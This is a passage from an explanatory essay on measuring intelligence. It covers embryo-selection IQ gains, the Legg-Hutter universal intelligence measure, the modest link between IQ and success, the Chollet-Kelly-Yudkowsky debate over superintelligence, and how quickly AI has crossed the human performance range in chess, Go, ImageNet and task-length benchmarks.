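gain = expected lead of the best embryo × standard deviation of predicted IQ among the embryos

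*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) assumed that predicted IQ had a standard deviation of 7.5 points among a couple's embryos. The embryo with the highest predicted IQ out of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean of the ten, so selecting it gives a gain of about 11.5 points.

Existing scores predict much less. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* presents a score that explains 16.4 percent of the variance on a reasoning test in UK Biobank. Among siblings, a difference of one standard deviation in the score corresponds to a difference of 0.355 standard deviations in ability, or 5.3 IQ points. Siblings share much of their DNA, so their scores vary only about 0.71 times as much as those of unrelated people. The gain from selecting the highest-scoring of ten embryos is therefore 1.54 × 0.71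 × 5.3, or about 6 points.

The study's published version, *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026), leaves out the details of the algorithm, so outsiders can't fully check the score, but the result is consistent with other work. Lin (2026), in *What do polygenic scores really predict*, says the best scores explain up to 18 percent of the variance in cognitive and educational outcomes.

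| Estimate | Gain from the best of ten embryos |
|---|---|
| Hsu, in Nautilus | 15 points or more |
| Shulman and Bostrom | 11.5 points |
| The new score of 2026 | about 6 points |

To gain 15 IQ points by choosing among ten embryos, parents would need a polygenic score that explained about 85 percent of the variance in IQ, which is more than the heritability in most estimates. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an online analysis that extends Shulman and Bostrom's work, put the upper limit on the gain from scores based on common variants at 9 points. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* put it at about 6, and noted that a person's IQ score typically differs by 8 points on a retest a month later. An average gain of 6 points would be real, but parents couldn't count on seeing it in their own child.

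Choosing among more embryos helps only slightly. With twenty, the gain would rise from about 6 points to 7, and Visscher and colleagues cite calculations that a gain of one standard deviation would take tens of thousands of embryos. Shulman and Bostrom therefore expected embryo selection to have significant but not drastic effects over 50 years. They thought much larger changes might follow if scientists learned to make eggs and sperm from stem cells, since a laboratory could then select over several generations without waiting for anyone to grow up. At 6 points per generation, it would take 20 generations to go from an IQ of 100 to 220, if the score still predicted IQ in people so different from those it was based on. A single round of selection would produce a child within the human range, so it can't test Hsu's extrapolation.

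### A measure without a population

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a measure that doesn't depend on how people vary. They wanted to compare machines, some of which might outperform others by many orders of magnitude. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent, meaning a person, animal or machine, takes actions in an environment and receives observations and rewards. Its universal intelligence is

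Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate, and each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

A hypothetical example with only three environments shows how the measure favours general ability.

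| Complexity | Weight | Reward of a general learner | Reward of a specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.1 | 1 |
| **Weighted total** | | **0.28** | **0.03** |

The specialist is perfect at the hardest task but scores much lower overall. For the same reason, the chess computer Deep Blue would score below a very simple program that can learn a little about almost anything.

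Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. IQ tests rely on it too. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for defining intelligence. Under Legg and Hutter's weighting, an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹, so skill at anything as complicated as running a hospital would hardly affect the total.

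The weights also depend on the programming language. If one language needs ten more bits than another to describe an environment, that environment's weight is 1,024 times smaller in the first language. No computer program can calculate K for every environment, so researchers can only approximate the measure. Legg and Hutter call this the main drawback of their definition.

Researchers can measure the difference between species on a single task. In the odd-one-out test, for example, chimpanzees needed 23 times as many trials as six-year-old children. That ratio doesn't depend on how much chimpanzees or children differ among themselves. However, it might be 2 to 1 or 1,000 to 1 on another task.

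## Does the modest link between IQ and success limit what a superintelligence could do?

People with higher IQs tend to do better at work and earn more, but the link is modest, and the people with the very highest IQs don't run the world. This doesn't show that a superintelligence would also gain little power from its intelligence, though some writers conclude that it does. Correlations among people depend on how much people differ, and a superintelligence could be far outside that range. The human lead over chimpanzees shows that large differences in intelligence can matter enormously, but it doesn't show that the benefits continue at the same rate above the human level. The better sceptical arguments are about what a superintelligence would need from the rest of the world, such as experiments and people's cooperation.

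### The sceptics' argument

In November 2017 François Chollet, the engineer who created the Keras software for building neural networks, published an essay against Good's idea that machines could design ever better machines. Yudkowsky quoted and answered much of it in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. Chollet drew his main evidence from human lives. He argued that if the brain alone determined how well someone solves problems, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems that had seemed unsolvable and take over the world, and he pointed out that in practice they don't.

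His explanation was that a mind depends on its surroundings. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken a single language with fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. He thought people's surroundings still limit them more than their brains do. Improving only the brain would be like speeding up only the conveyor belt in a factory. He expected an AI with a superhuman brain in a human body to achieve no more than a smart person does today.

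In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) used "thinkism" to mean the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argued that curing cancer takes experiments on living cells, which grow at the same speed however smart the scientist is, and that physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Kelly also doubted that intelligence can increase forever, and asked how we know that humans aren't already near the limit.

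### How well do tests predict performance at work?

Hunt (2011), in *What Use Is Intelligence?*, considers "life success" too vague to relate to intelligence or almost any other trait, and recommends studying particular kinds of success. Psychologists have studied job performance in great detail, and an influential 1998 summary put its correlation with ability tests at 0.51. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, lowered the estimate to about 0.3 and found that structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions, predict job performance better than ability tests do.

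The disagreement is about range restriction. Researchers can measure performance only among people who got the job. If an employer hires only high scorers, the workers' scores vary less than the applicants' did, which lowers the correlation. Researchers therefore adjust it upwards to estimate the correlation among applicants. The figure of 0.51 came from a correlation of 0.37 among workers, adjusted on the assumption that the standard deviation of their scores was only 67 percent of the applicants'.

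Sackett and colleagues found the assumption implausible. About 80 percent of the studies behind the old figure tested people who already had their jobs, and employers had usually chosen them by other methods, such as interviews. None of the other methods Sackett and colleagues examined had a correlation with ability tests above about 0.5. If an employer uses such a method to hire the top 30 percent of applicants, the spread of test scores among those hired is still about 90 percent of the spread among all applicants. In a later set of 264 studies, it was 94 percent, and correcting for that would raise a correlation of 0.37 only to 0.39.

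*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) disputes the advice to leave studies of existing workers uncorrected. Other critics object that the new estimate does not account for job complexity. Sackett and colleagues accept that their approach may give slightly low estimates, but they prefer this to large overestimates.

If scores and performance both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.51 means that the higher scorer of two randomly chosen workers will perform better about 67 percent of the time. At a correlation of 0.3, this falls to about 60 percent. Ability is useful to employers but far from decisive, as Chollet would expect.

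### Does ability stop mattering near the top?

Some researchers think the benefits of ability level off at an IQ of about 120, according to *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability*. The long-term study of gifted children that Hsu cites, the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, is evidence against this. Its researchers gave bright children of about 12 the SAT, a college admission test hard enough to show differences among them. Children with higher scores went on to achieve more, even within the top 1 percent. That group ranges from an IQ of 135 to, in principle, about 195, as wide a range as from 75 to 135. But the study measured achievements such as doctorates and patents rather than power.

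*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) reports a different pattern in the wages and military test scores of 59,000 Swedish men. Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men who earned just less. Ability also levelled off among the most prestigious occupations, though less clearly. Linköping University (2023) reports that differences in prestige among jobs such as accountant, doctor, judge and member of parliament were unrelated to cognitive ability.

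Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö studied over 350,000 men each in neighbouring Finland and Norway and found no plateau. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) reproduces their summary. In both countries, average ability rose most steeply among the highest earners. The top 1 percent scored one standard deviation above men with median earnings, and almost none of them had very low scores.

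*On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023), an earlier analysis, gives more detail for Finland. Men at the 80th percentile of earnings were on average at the 60th percentile of ability, those at the 90th were at the 68th, and those in the top 1 percent were at the 80th. Terviö could not explain why Sweden differs from Finland. Top earners may report more of their income as returns on capital in one country than in the other, or some future top earners in Sweden may not have tried hard on the test.

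The Swedish result concerns how able high earners are, but predicting the effect of more ability requires knowing how much people at each level of ability earn. Terviö also examined this and found that average earnings rose at every level of ability, more steeply near the top. In a Finnish study of patents that he cites, about 7 percent of men with the highest score on a test with abstract shapes were inventors, compared with less than 1 percent of men below the median. These data give no sign that ability matters less as it increases, at least within the range that the army's tests can measure.

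Chief executives often have high cognitive ability, but they tend to stand out in other traits too. *Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, combined Swedish men's cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height at 18 into a single measure. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 5 percent on this measure. Very few men in the top 5 percent run large companies, so these traits aren't enough to make someone a chief executive. Chief executives differed from people in other highly skilled professions mostly in non-cognitive ability. Yudkowsky once wrote that the executives and investors he met at a private conference seemed much smarter than average, though he admitted the sample was cherry-picked.

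A modest correlation predicts Chollet's observation about very high IQs. If ability and success correlate at 0.3, we should expect someone six standard deviations above average in ability, as Hsu estimates von Neumann was, to be only 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 standard deviations above average in success, or in about the top 4 percent. The most successful person out of 8 billion would be about 6.3 standard deviations above average in success, but their expected ability is only 0.3 × 6.3 = 1.9 standard deviations above average, an IQ of about 128.

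A modest correlation among people doesn't imply that an enormous difference in ability would have only a small effect. With a correlation of 0.3, the same straight line predicts that a mind 100 standard deviations above average in ability would be 30 above average in success, far beyond anyone who has ever lived. Hsu's extrapolation showed why we shouldn't trust a line that far from the data.

### The reply from chimpanzees

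Yudkowsky replies that Chollet's argument would also have ruled out what humans have achieved. Humans walked on the Moon even though the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than other people's, so his life can't show what such a brain could do. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected more directly to Chollet's evidence, naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein as very intelligent people who did achieve extraordinary things.

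Yudkowsky and Nate Soares repeat the reply in *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that nerds don't run the world, but they use "intelligence" to mean what separates humans from mice. Chief executives and professors all have it, so comparing them can't show how much it matters.

The statistics of range restriction make this precise. Imagine a wide population that includes both humans and chimpanzees, in which ability and success correlate at 0.9. With both measured in standard deviations of that population,

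success = 0.9 × ability + everything else

Ability accounts for 0.9² = 0.81 of the variance in success, and everything else accounts for 0.19. Now take a group, such as humans, whose ability has only one tenth of the spread. The variance of ability is then 0.01, so ability contributes only 0.81 × 0.01 = 0.0081. Everything else still contributes 0.19, which gives a total of 0.1981. The correlation in the narrow group is

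√(0.0081 / 0.1981) = 0.20

In general, if *r* is the correlation in the wide population and *u* is the spread of ability in the narrow group divided by its spread in the wide one,

correlation in the narrow group = *r* × *u* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*² × *u*²)

Each extra unit of ability still adds 0.9 units of success. But ability now explains only 4 percent of the differences in success, because the group's members differ so little in ability.

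We can also use the formula in reverse. The table shows what a correlation among humans would become in a population with a wider spread of ability.

| Correlation among humans | 3 times the spread | 10 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The formula brings any positive correlation close to 1 if we assume a wide enough spread of ability, and nobody knows how much wider the spread would be with chimpanzees included. Psychologists can't agree on the right correction even for job applicants, who all take the same test. The formula therefore shows only that ability could be almost decisive across species despite a modest correlation among humans.

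### Why the formula can't settle the question

The formula assumes that, at every level of ability, each extra unit of ability brings the same average gain in success, and success varies equally around its average. Sceptics and believers in superintelligence disagree about these assumptions, so neither side can use the formula as proof.

Chollet's factory suggests a different rule, in which achievement equals the smaller of ability and opportunity. Suppose opportunity allows 10 units of achievement. A chimpanzee with an ability of 1 achieves 1, and people with abilities from 8 to 12 achieve between 8 and 10. A superintelligence with an ability of 1,000 achieves 10, the same as the most able people. This rule fits the comparison with chimpanzees as well as a straight line does, because that comparison includes no abilities above ours.

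Yudkowsky replies that intelligence creates new opportunities. Someone from 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner would not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because it depends on a relation between pressure and temperature that nobody then knew. He points out that if people had already used every opportunity their surroundings offer, technology should be no more advanced in a hundred years than it is now. This is a good objection to a fixed limit, but opportunities could still grow more slowly than ability, in which case a superintelligence would gain less than the straight line predicts.

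He also argues that the best human performance is a poor guide to what is possible. His example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. After three days, it played far better than any human. Yudkowsky writes that not even von Neumann could have reinvented the strategy of Go alone and then beaten the world's best players. AlphaGo Zero's play shows that ability need not stop near the human maximum. But in Go both players have the same board and can make any legal move, so the example doesn't show how far superior ability can overcome a lack of money, laboratories or allies.

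### Does the human lead belong to societies?

Sceptics answer the comparison with chimpanzees by attributing the human lead to societies, as in the Moon landing objection above. Chollet wrote that human intelligence is mostly in our civilization, in tools such as books and computers, and that each brain is only one part of it. He mentioned reports of children who grew up in the wild and could no longer learn language when they returned. On this view, civilization as a whole will create superhuman AI, and a single AI will be no more able to design its own successor than a single person is.

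The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that political leaders are powerful because millions of people accept their authority, not because they think better than everyone else. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain became powerful partly because it had many people like him. Patel also warns against defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, as Legg and Hutter do. Stalin might then be the most intelligent person who ever lived, and intelligence would bring power by definition.

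Culture explains much of the human lead over chimpanzees, but chimpanzees that grow up in human homes don't acquire human culture, so individual brains matter too. Yudkowsky adds that groups of people combine their thinking badly. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people, who discussed their moves online with help from four strong players. This is limited evidence, since it was one game and Kasparov had learned from generations of earlier players.

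AlphaGo Zero is better evidence, because it outdid the whole human tradition of Go without learning from human games. It still depended on civilization, since people had to design the program and build its computers. But it shows that a system can sometimes surpass what a society knows without learning it first.

Even if humans owe their lead over other species to their societies, AI systems could form a society too. A reader who replied to Patel imagined thousands of nearly identical copies of one AI, which could combine a physicist's understanding of nature with a politician's understanding of people. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary markets, but he doubts that a single AI would do it by outthinking the world. Yudkowsky considers this difference unimportant, because a hundred cooperating agents can have the same effect as one. The difference does affect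 timing, though, because a firm has to win customers and sign contracts, which would give other people more time to respond.

### How much can thinking replace experiments?

Kelly's argument also applies to a society of AIs, which would still have to wait for experiments. Suppose a medical project takes ten years, with four spent thinking and six waiting for results. Instant thinking would still leave six years, so the project would be less than twice as fast. Simulations help only partly. Kelly argues that a simulation can run faster than the real process only if it leaves something out, and that researchers then have to check it against the real process, which runs at its usual speed.

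But better thinking can also change which experiments are necessary. If half of the waiting in the example was for experiments that a better scientist would have skipped, the project would take three years. A simulation can also leave out details that don't affect the answer. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead without simulating every rock on the Moon. Living cells are harder to simulate, because scientists often don't know which details matter.

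Yudkowsky allows for bottlenecks. He suggests that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster but still had to run their programs on ordinary computers, progress might still be 50 times faster, partly because they would choose experiments that needed less computing. He made up the 50-fold figure as an illustration. Kelly also expects AI to accelerate discovery significantly, but he and Yudkowsky disagree about how much evidence a very good reasoner needs. The amount probably varies widely between fields. A mathematician can prove a theorem by thought alone, whereas testing whether a drug prevents dementia takes years.

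### A large gap without a single scale

Kelly's other main objection is that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no human could do, and nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. Kelly expects AI systems to be better than humans at some kinds of thinking and worse at others, and he thinks specialists will always outperform a mind that does everything. Chollet goes further, saying that general intelligence doesn't exist. He relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems.

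The theorem is correct but has little bearing on the real world, because most possible problems have no pattern to learn. Yudkowsky explains this with coins. After *M* heads and *N* tails, a simple rule of prediction gives the next toss a chance of heads of

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule puts the chance of heads at 151/227, or about two thirds. Its estimate soon gets close to the true bias of any coin, whereas always predicting 73 percent works well only for a coin with that bias. A person is more general still, and will notice if heads and tails alternate. The rule handles more of the patterns that really occur than the fixed prediction does, and a person handles more than the rule, but none of the three would beat chance if every sequence of tosses were equally likely.

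In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Kelly that intelligence isn't a single quantity. They also accept that more computing power won't always produce a smarter AI, and that greater intelligence won't always bring more power. But animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and humans are still far ahead of chimpanzees. They think a superintelligence could have limitations of its own and be just as far ahead of us.

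In a hypothetical example, one agent scores 10, 9 and 2 on three abilities, and another scores 3, 2 and 5. Neither is better at everything, so we can't rank them without deciding how much each ability counts. But the first agent has the higher weighted total whenever the third ability gets less than 70 percent of the weight. If success depends mainly on the first two abilities, the first agent will usually win, even though no single number describes its intelligence.

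The 2026 paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* also rejects the idea that we can rank all minds on one scale. It argues that an AI may have outstanding general intelligence even if it fails at something obvious, and that an extremely high IQ score doesn't guarantee that an AI has the abilities almost any person with that score would have.

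## How wide is the human range of intelligence, judged by how long AI takes to cross it?

AI took about 50 years to go from beginner to better than any human at chess, and more than 30 years at Go. It took only three years to go from untrained to trained human performance at naming objects in photographs. Language models went from about 5 percent to nearly full marks on a test of research-level mathematics in 14 months, yet in 2026 they still fell short at open-ended AI research. The human range is therefore wider on many tasks than readers of Yudkowsky once expected. But these times depend on the task and on how researchers built the systems, so we can't use them to measure how much people's brains differ.

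### The scale from mouse to Einstein

In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that everyday life makes us picture intelligence as a line from the "village idiot" to Einstein. His own line had a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end and continued far to the right. He put the two humans almost side by side because their brains have the same parts, such as a prefrontal cortex and a cerebellum, with at most minor genetic differences. Farther right he imagined minds such as a computer the size of Jupiter. He admitted that science fiction isn't evidence, but he thought the evolved brain was badly designed for abstract work, since a person with trillions of synapses has to concentrate fully to multiply two three-digit numbers.

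The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Several readers of Overcoming Bias, the blog that published the essay, agreed because Einstein could understand and solve many more problems than the village idiot. Another reader pointed out that mice also have a prefrontal cortex and a cerebellum, so a list of shared parts can't show that two humans are closer to each other than to a mouse. Tooby and Cosmides's argument from sexual reproduction better supports the idea that all humans share one design.

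Anna Salamon, another commenter, suggested that the line could represent either how much design work it takes to build a mind or how much that mind can accomplish. Humans are close together if the line represents design work, because evolution needed far longer to produce the difference between chimpanzees and humans than the differences among humans. She thought it was less obvious that humans are close together in what they can accomplish, so Hofstadter and Yudkowsky could both be right.

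Yudkowsky called this a fair point but doubted that the two scales would differ much. He warned that a biased measure, such as the number of times someone has invented general relativity, can make Einstein's lead as large as we like. He also wanted to measure whatever produces accomplishments rather than the accomplishments themselves, because an Einstein locked in an asylum would accomplish less than an identical Einstein at a university. He imagined a virus killing so many highly intelligent people that the whole distribution moves down by one standard deviation. He expected that the next generation would still have physicists, and that they would be people who in our world might have managed a McDonald's.

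### A prediction the essay doesn't make

People have associated three claims with the drawing:

- Human brains are nearly alike in design.
- Minds far more intelligent than Einstein are possible.
- Once AI reaches the bottom of the human range, it will soon pass the top.

The essay contains claims about brain design and the room for intelligence above ours, but no prediction about how fast AI would cross the human range. Many readers added one. In *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*, Barnett (2019) took the drawing to imply that computers would probably rush past the human level, and quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom: "The train doesn't stop at Humanville Station."

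The blogger Scott Alexander drew the same conclusion. His *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a gradual scenario in which AI gains two points a year on a scale of intelligence. It matches the village idiot in 2050, an average person in 2070 and Einstein in 2120, so people have 70 years to adapt. He later wrote that if the drawing is right about distances, AI might instead reach the average person's level on January 1, 2040 and Einstein's the next day.

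In a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky said that at some point AI would probably improve very fast, over weeks or hours rather than years or decades. But he based that prediction on more than the similarity of human brains.

### Why similar brains don't make progress easy

Katja Grace, who led the research project AI Impacts, argued in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015) that the similarity of human brains does not imply that AI will cross the human range quickly. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look almost the same. Some reach a few hundred miles per hour, while others barely crawl because they have broken parts. Someone building their first car might see how alike these cars are and wrongly conclude that once their own reaches two miles per hour, it will soon match the fastest. Fixing a broken fuel tank takes an afternoon, but engineers took about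 two centuries to get from the first slow car to a rocket car.

People may differ for a similar reason. Every generation brings new harmful mutations, and natural selection slowly removes them. The number that an average person carries, the mutational load, settles where the two balance:

average load = new harmful mutations per person / share that selection removes per generation

Suppose each child has one new harmful mutation on average, and selection removes 1 percent of the existing ones in each generation. The average person then carries 1/0.01 = 100 harmful mutations. If people inherit the mutations independently, the standard deviation is √100 = 10, and about 95 percent of people carry between 80 and 120. If each mutation makes the brain work slightly worse, people will differ in intelligence. This calculation doesn't depend on how hard it would be to design a better brain, so we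 can't infer that difficulty from the differences among people.

Grace's most extreme example is a dead brain, which can closely resemble a living one. AI passed the level of dead humans long ago, and nobody took this as a sign that it would soon pass living ones. A reader objected that a dead brain lacks the electrical activity that matters most. Grace replied that this was her point, since two brains can look alike and differ in what matters.

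Her argument shows only that the similarity of human brains is poor evidence that AI will cross the human range quickly. It doesn't show that the crossing will be slow, and it doesn't affect the claims about brain design or the room for intelligence above the human level. She acknowledged that the differences among people would be more informative if the harm from a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a small improvement.

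### Fifty years of chess, three years of pictures

A better way to test the claim about speed is to look at tasks on which AI has already passed humans. Chess has the longest record. Players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two ratings:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

Chess programs took 49 years to cross the human range, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). The first complete chess program was rated about 800 in 1957, the level of a beginner, and a program called Rybka reached 2,902 in 2006, above the highest human rating ever, 2,882. On this scale, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 percent. Deep Blue had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but one match doesn't show that it was the better player overall. The starting date is uncertain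 because the 1957 rating comes from a graph that gives no source.

By 2020 the best program had a rating of 3,558. The formula gives it an expected score of 98 percent against the strongest human player ever, which supports the claim that abilities well above the human range are possible, at least in chess. Programs gained about 43 points a year while they crossed the human range and about 47 a year in the 14 years after that, so they improved at about the same rate within the human range as above it.

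| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Superhuman, 2006 | About 49 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Superhuman, 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | About 20 |
| Naming pictures | Untrained human, 2012 | Trained human, 2015 | 3 |

The Go dates come from *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020), and the figure for StarCraft, a strategy video game, comes from AI Impacts (2020). *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) compares people and programs on a large collection of photographs, with five guesses at what each one shows. Five untrained people were right between 74 and 89 percent of the time, with a median of 81 percent. The best program scored 72 percent in 2010 and 85 percent in 2012. In 2015 a program scored 95.5 percent, passing the 94.9 percent scored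 by the better of two trained people.

AI probably crossed the human range on ImageNet quickly partly because that range is narrow. The trained people had practised on a few hundred photographs, whereas chess champions practise for hours a day from childhood. If naming photographs were a professional sport, the best humans might have stayed ahead for longer. Chess ratings reflect both talent and training, so the 49 years AI took to cross the human range in chess don't measure how much people differ in general intelligence.

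These histories also reflect how long researchers took to find good methods and get fast enough computers. The field of computer Go took more than 30 years to cross the human range, but once researchers had the right method, AlphaGo Zero crossed it in three days. The claim that AI would cross the range quickly was therefore correct for that program, though not for the history of Go.

Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, thought a more general AI would probably cross the human range as slowly as chess programs did. If many narrow skills each pass through the range gradually and at different times, their combination should be gradual too. But she also saw a reason for doubt in how much chess programs and brains gain from added capacity. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 Elo points per doubling of hardware, while she very roughly estimated that human brains gain 300 per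 doubling in size. Going from 800 to 2,882 Elo takes 35 to 69 doublings at the chess programs' rate and seven at the brains' rate. If an AI improved with hardware as much as brains seem to improve with size, it would cross the range much sooner.

But her estimate for brains extrapolates the correlation between brain size and intelligence to people seven standard deviations above average. The same kind of extrapolation gave a chimpanzee an IQ of 71.

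### Alexander's attempts to explain the slow crossing

Alexander found both Yudkowsky's drawing and Grace's histories convincing, and he tried to reconcile them in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). He doubted that mutational load was enough, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still seemed immeasurably greater than the gap between that person and Einstein.

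The human range in chess may be wide even if all brains are nearly alike, because brains evolved for other things and some players may use them far more efficiently than others. Alexander compares bad players to a girl whose powerful gaming computer is locked so that it runs only Minecraft. She needs a calculator for her homework, so she builds one from blocks inside the game, and it manages a couple of operations per second. Masters may use much more of the brain's real power. This explanation fits driving less well, because driving relies on vision and movement, which brains did evolve for, yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to him stuck between the worst and the best human drivers.

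Another possibility is that AI is far above humans at some parts of a task and far below them at others, so that its overall performance falls within the human range. A self-driving car of that time had faster reflexes than any person but handled ice worse. Alexander thought this was certainly true to some extent, but he was surprised that the average fell within the human range so often.

He ended by suggesting that the drawing might be wrong and the human range enormous. Suppose that on an imaginary scale a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A project gaining a steady four points a year would reach the chimpanzee's level after 5 years and the village idiot's after 12.5, then take another 37.5 years to match Einstein. If humans are so far above other animals, mutations can make some people much less able than others and still leave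 them well above chimpanzees.

The scores are invented, and real measurements don't settle the matter. Alexander considered the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. It is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (5 times versus 3 times), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (5 points versus 2).

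If the human range is that wide, AI would probably take a long time to cross it. But Alexander also saw bad news in how quickly evolution produced humans from apelike ancestors. It suggests that intelligence may be easy to increase once a mind reaches a certain level, just as engineers who have built one hydrogen bomb can build a bigger one by adding hydrogen. Hsu's estimate of 100 standard deviations would leave plenty of room for such increases above the human range, even if AI crossed that range slowly.

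### If brains are alike in size, why do people differ so much?

Research on AI raises a related puzzle about the human range. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, and the loss falls only slowly as the model grows. Researchers describe this with a power law, in which each doubling in size lowers the loss by the same percentage. If that percentage is 5, halving the loss takes 13.5 doublings, which makes the model almost 12,000 times as large. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) contrasts the impressive progress of AI with these very poor returns.

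Human brains vary in size by much less than that. By the round figures used earlier, someone three standard deviations above average in brain volume has a brain only 1.7 times as large as that of someone three below. If the same law held for brains, this difference would lower the loss by about 4 percent. Yet a person with an IQ of 145 may make scientific discoveries, while a person with an IQ of 55 has trouble with simple reasoning. Beren (2022) describes this puzzle in *Scaling laws vs individual differences* and offers four possible answers.

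A small fall in loss might let a mind solve many more problems, if many problems happen to be just out of reach for human brains. Alternatively, the differences among people may be small but look large because we choose tests on which people differ. Test publishers do leave out tasks that nearly everyone can do, but Beren doubts that this explains everything, since the ability to advance technology matters by almost any standard.

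The third answer is mutational load. Harmful mutations might add noise to the brain's signals, which would damage long chains of reasoning most. Someone who gets each step of a 50-step argument right 99 percent of the time will complete it correctly 61 percent of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At 95 percent per step, the figure falls to 8 percent. A small difference in reliability can therefore produce a large difference in results between brains of the same size. On this view, nobody has yet reached the full potential of a human-sized brain.

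Beren's last answer is that people's brains may be connected differently, so that some improve more with size than others. He thinks this is less likely, because he would expect scientists to have noticed such differences. He favours a combination of mutational load and the idea that small improvements make many more problems solvable. In a LessWrong discussion of the same post, a commenter points out that two artificial networks can be identical except in size, but brains differ in other ways too. Many small genetic differences could affect how well brains learn, for example by changing how the timing of signals strengthens a connection.

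Grace's argument and Beren's favoured answers are compatible with the claim that human brains share a design. They suggest that small differences in how well that design works can have large effects on performance. A shared design is therefore no reason to expect a narrow range of performance.

### What Yudkowsky conceded in 2025

Language models tested the claim about speed more broadly than any board game had. In 2025 a user of X wrote that the chart with a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein was completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had "underestimated this distance, at least partially out of youthful idealism." He later explained that he meant the time AI needs to go from seeming to match a village idiot to seeming to match Einstein, and he had not changed his mind about how far intelligence can exceed Einstein's.

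He also defended himself by pointing out that the crossing had taken less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. He added that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, which OpenAI released in 2024. Five years is short compared with the time AI took to cross the human range in chess, or with the 70 years in Alexander's gradual scenario, but very long compared with the single day in his other scenario. Yudkowsky's weeks or hours are harder to compare, because he was predicting a sudden increase at some unspecified point, which might still happen.

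AI progress can also be measured by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that AI can do. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, gives about 30 seconds for the best model of 2022, 4 minutes for 2023, 40 minutes for 2024, 6 hours for 2025 and 12 hours for early 2026. That is an increase of 1,440 times, or a doubling about every four and a half months. Task length doesn't mark the bottom or top of the human range, because a task that takes twelve hours isn't always harder than one that takes ten minutes. These figures therefore measure how fast AI is improving, but not how far it has to go.

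### Does knowledge stand in for learning ability?

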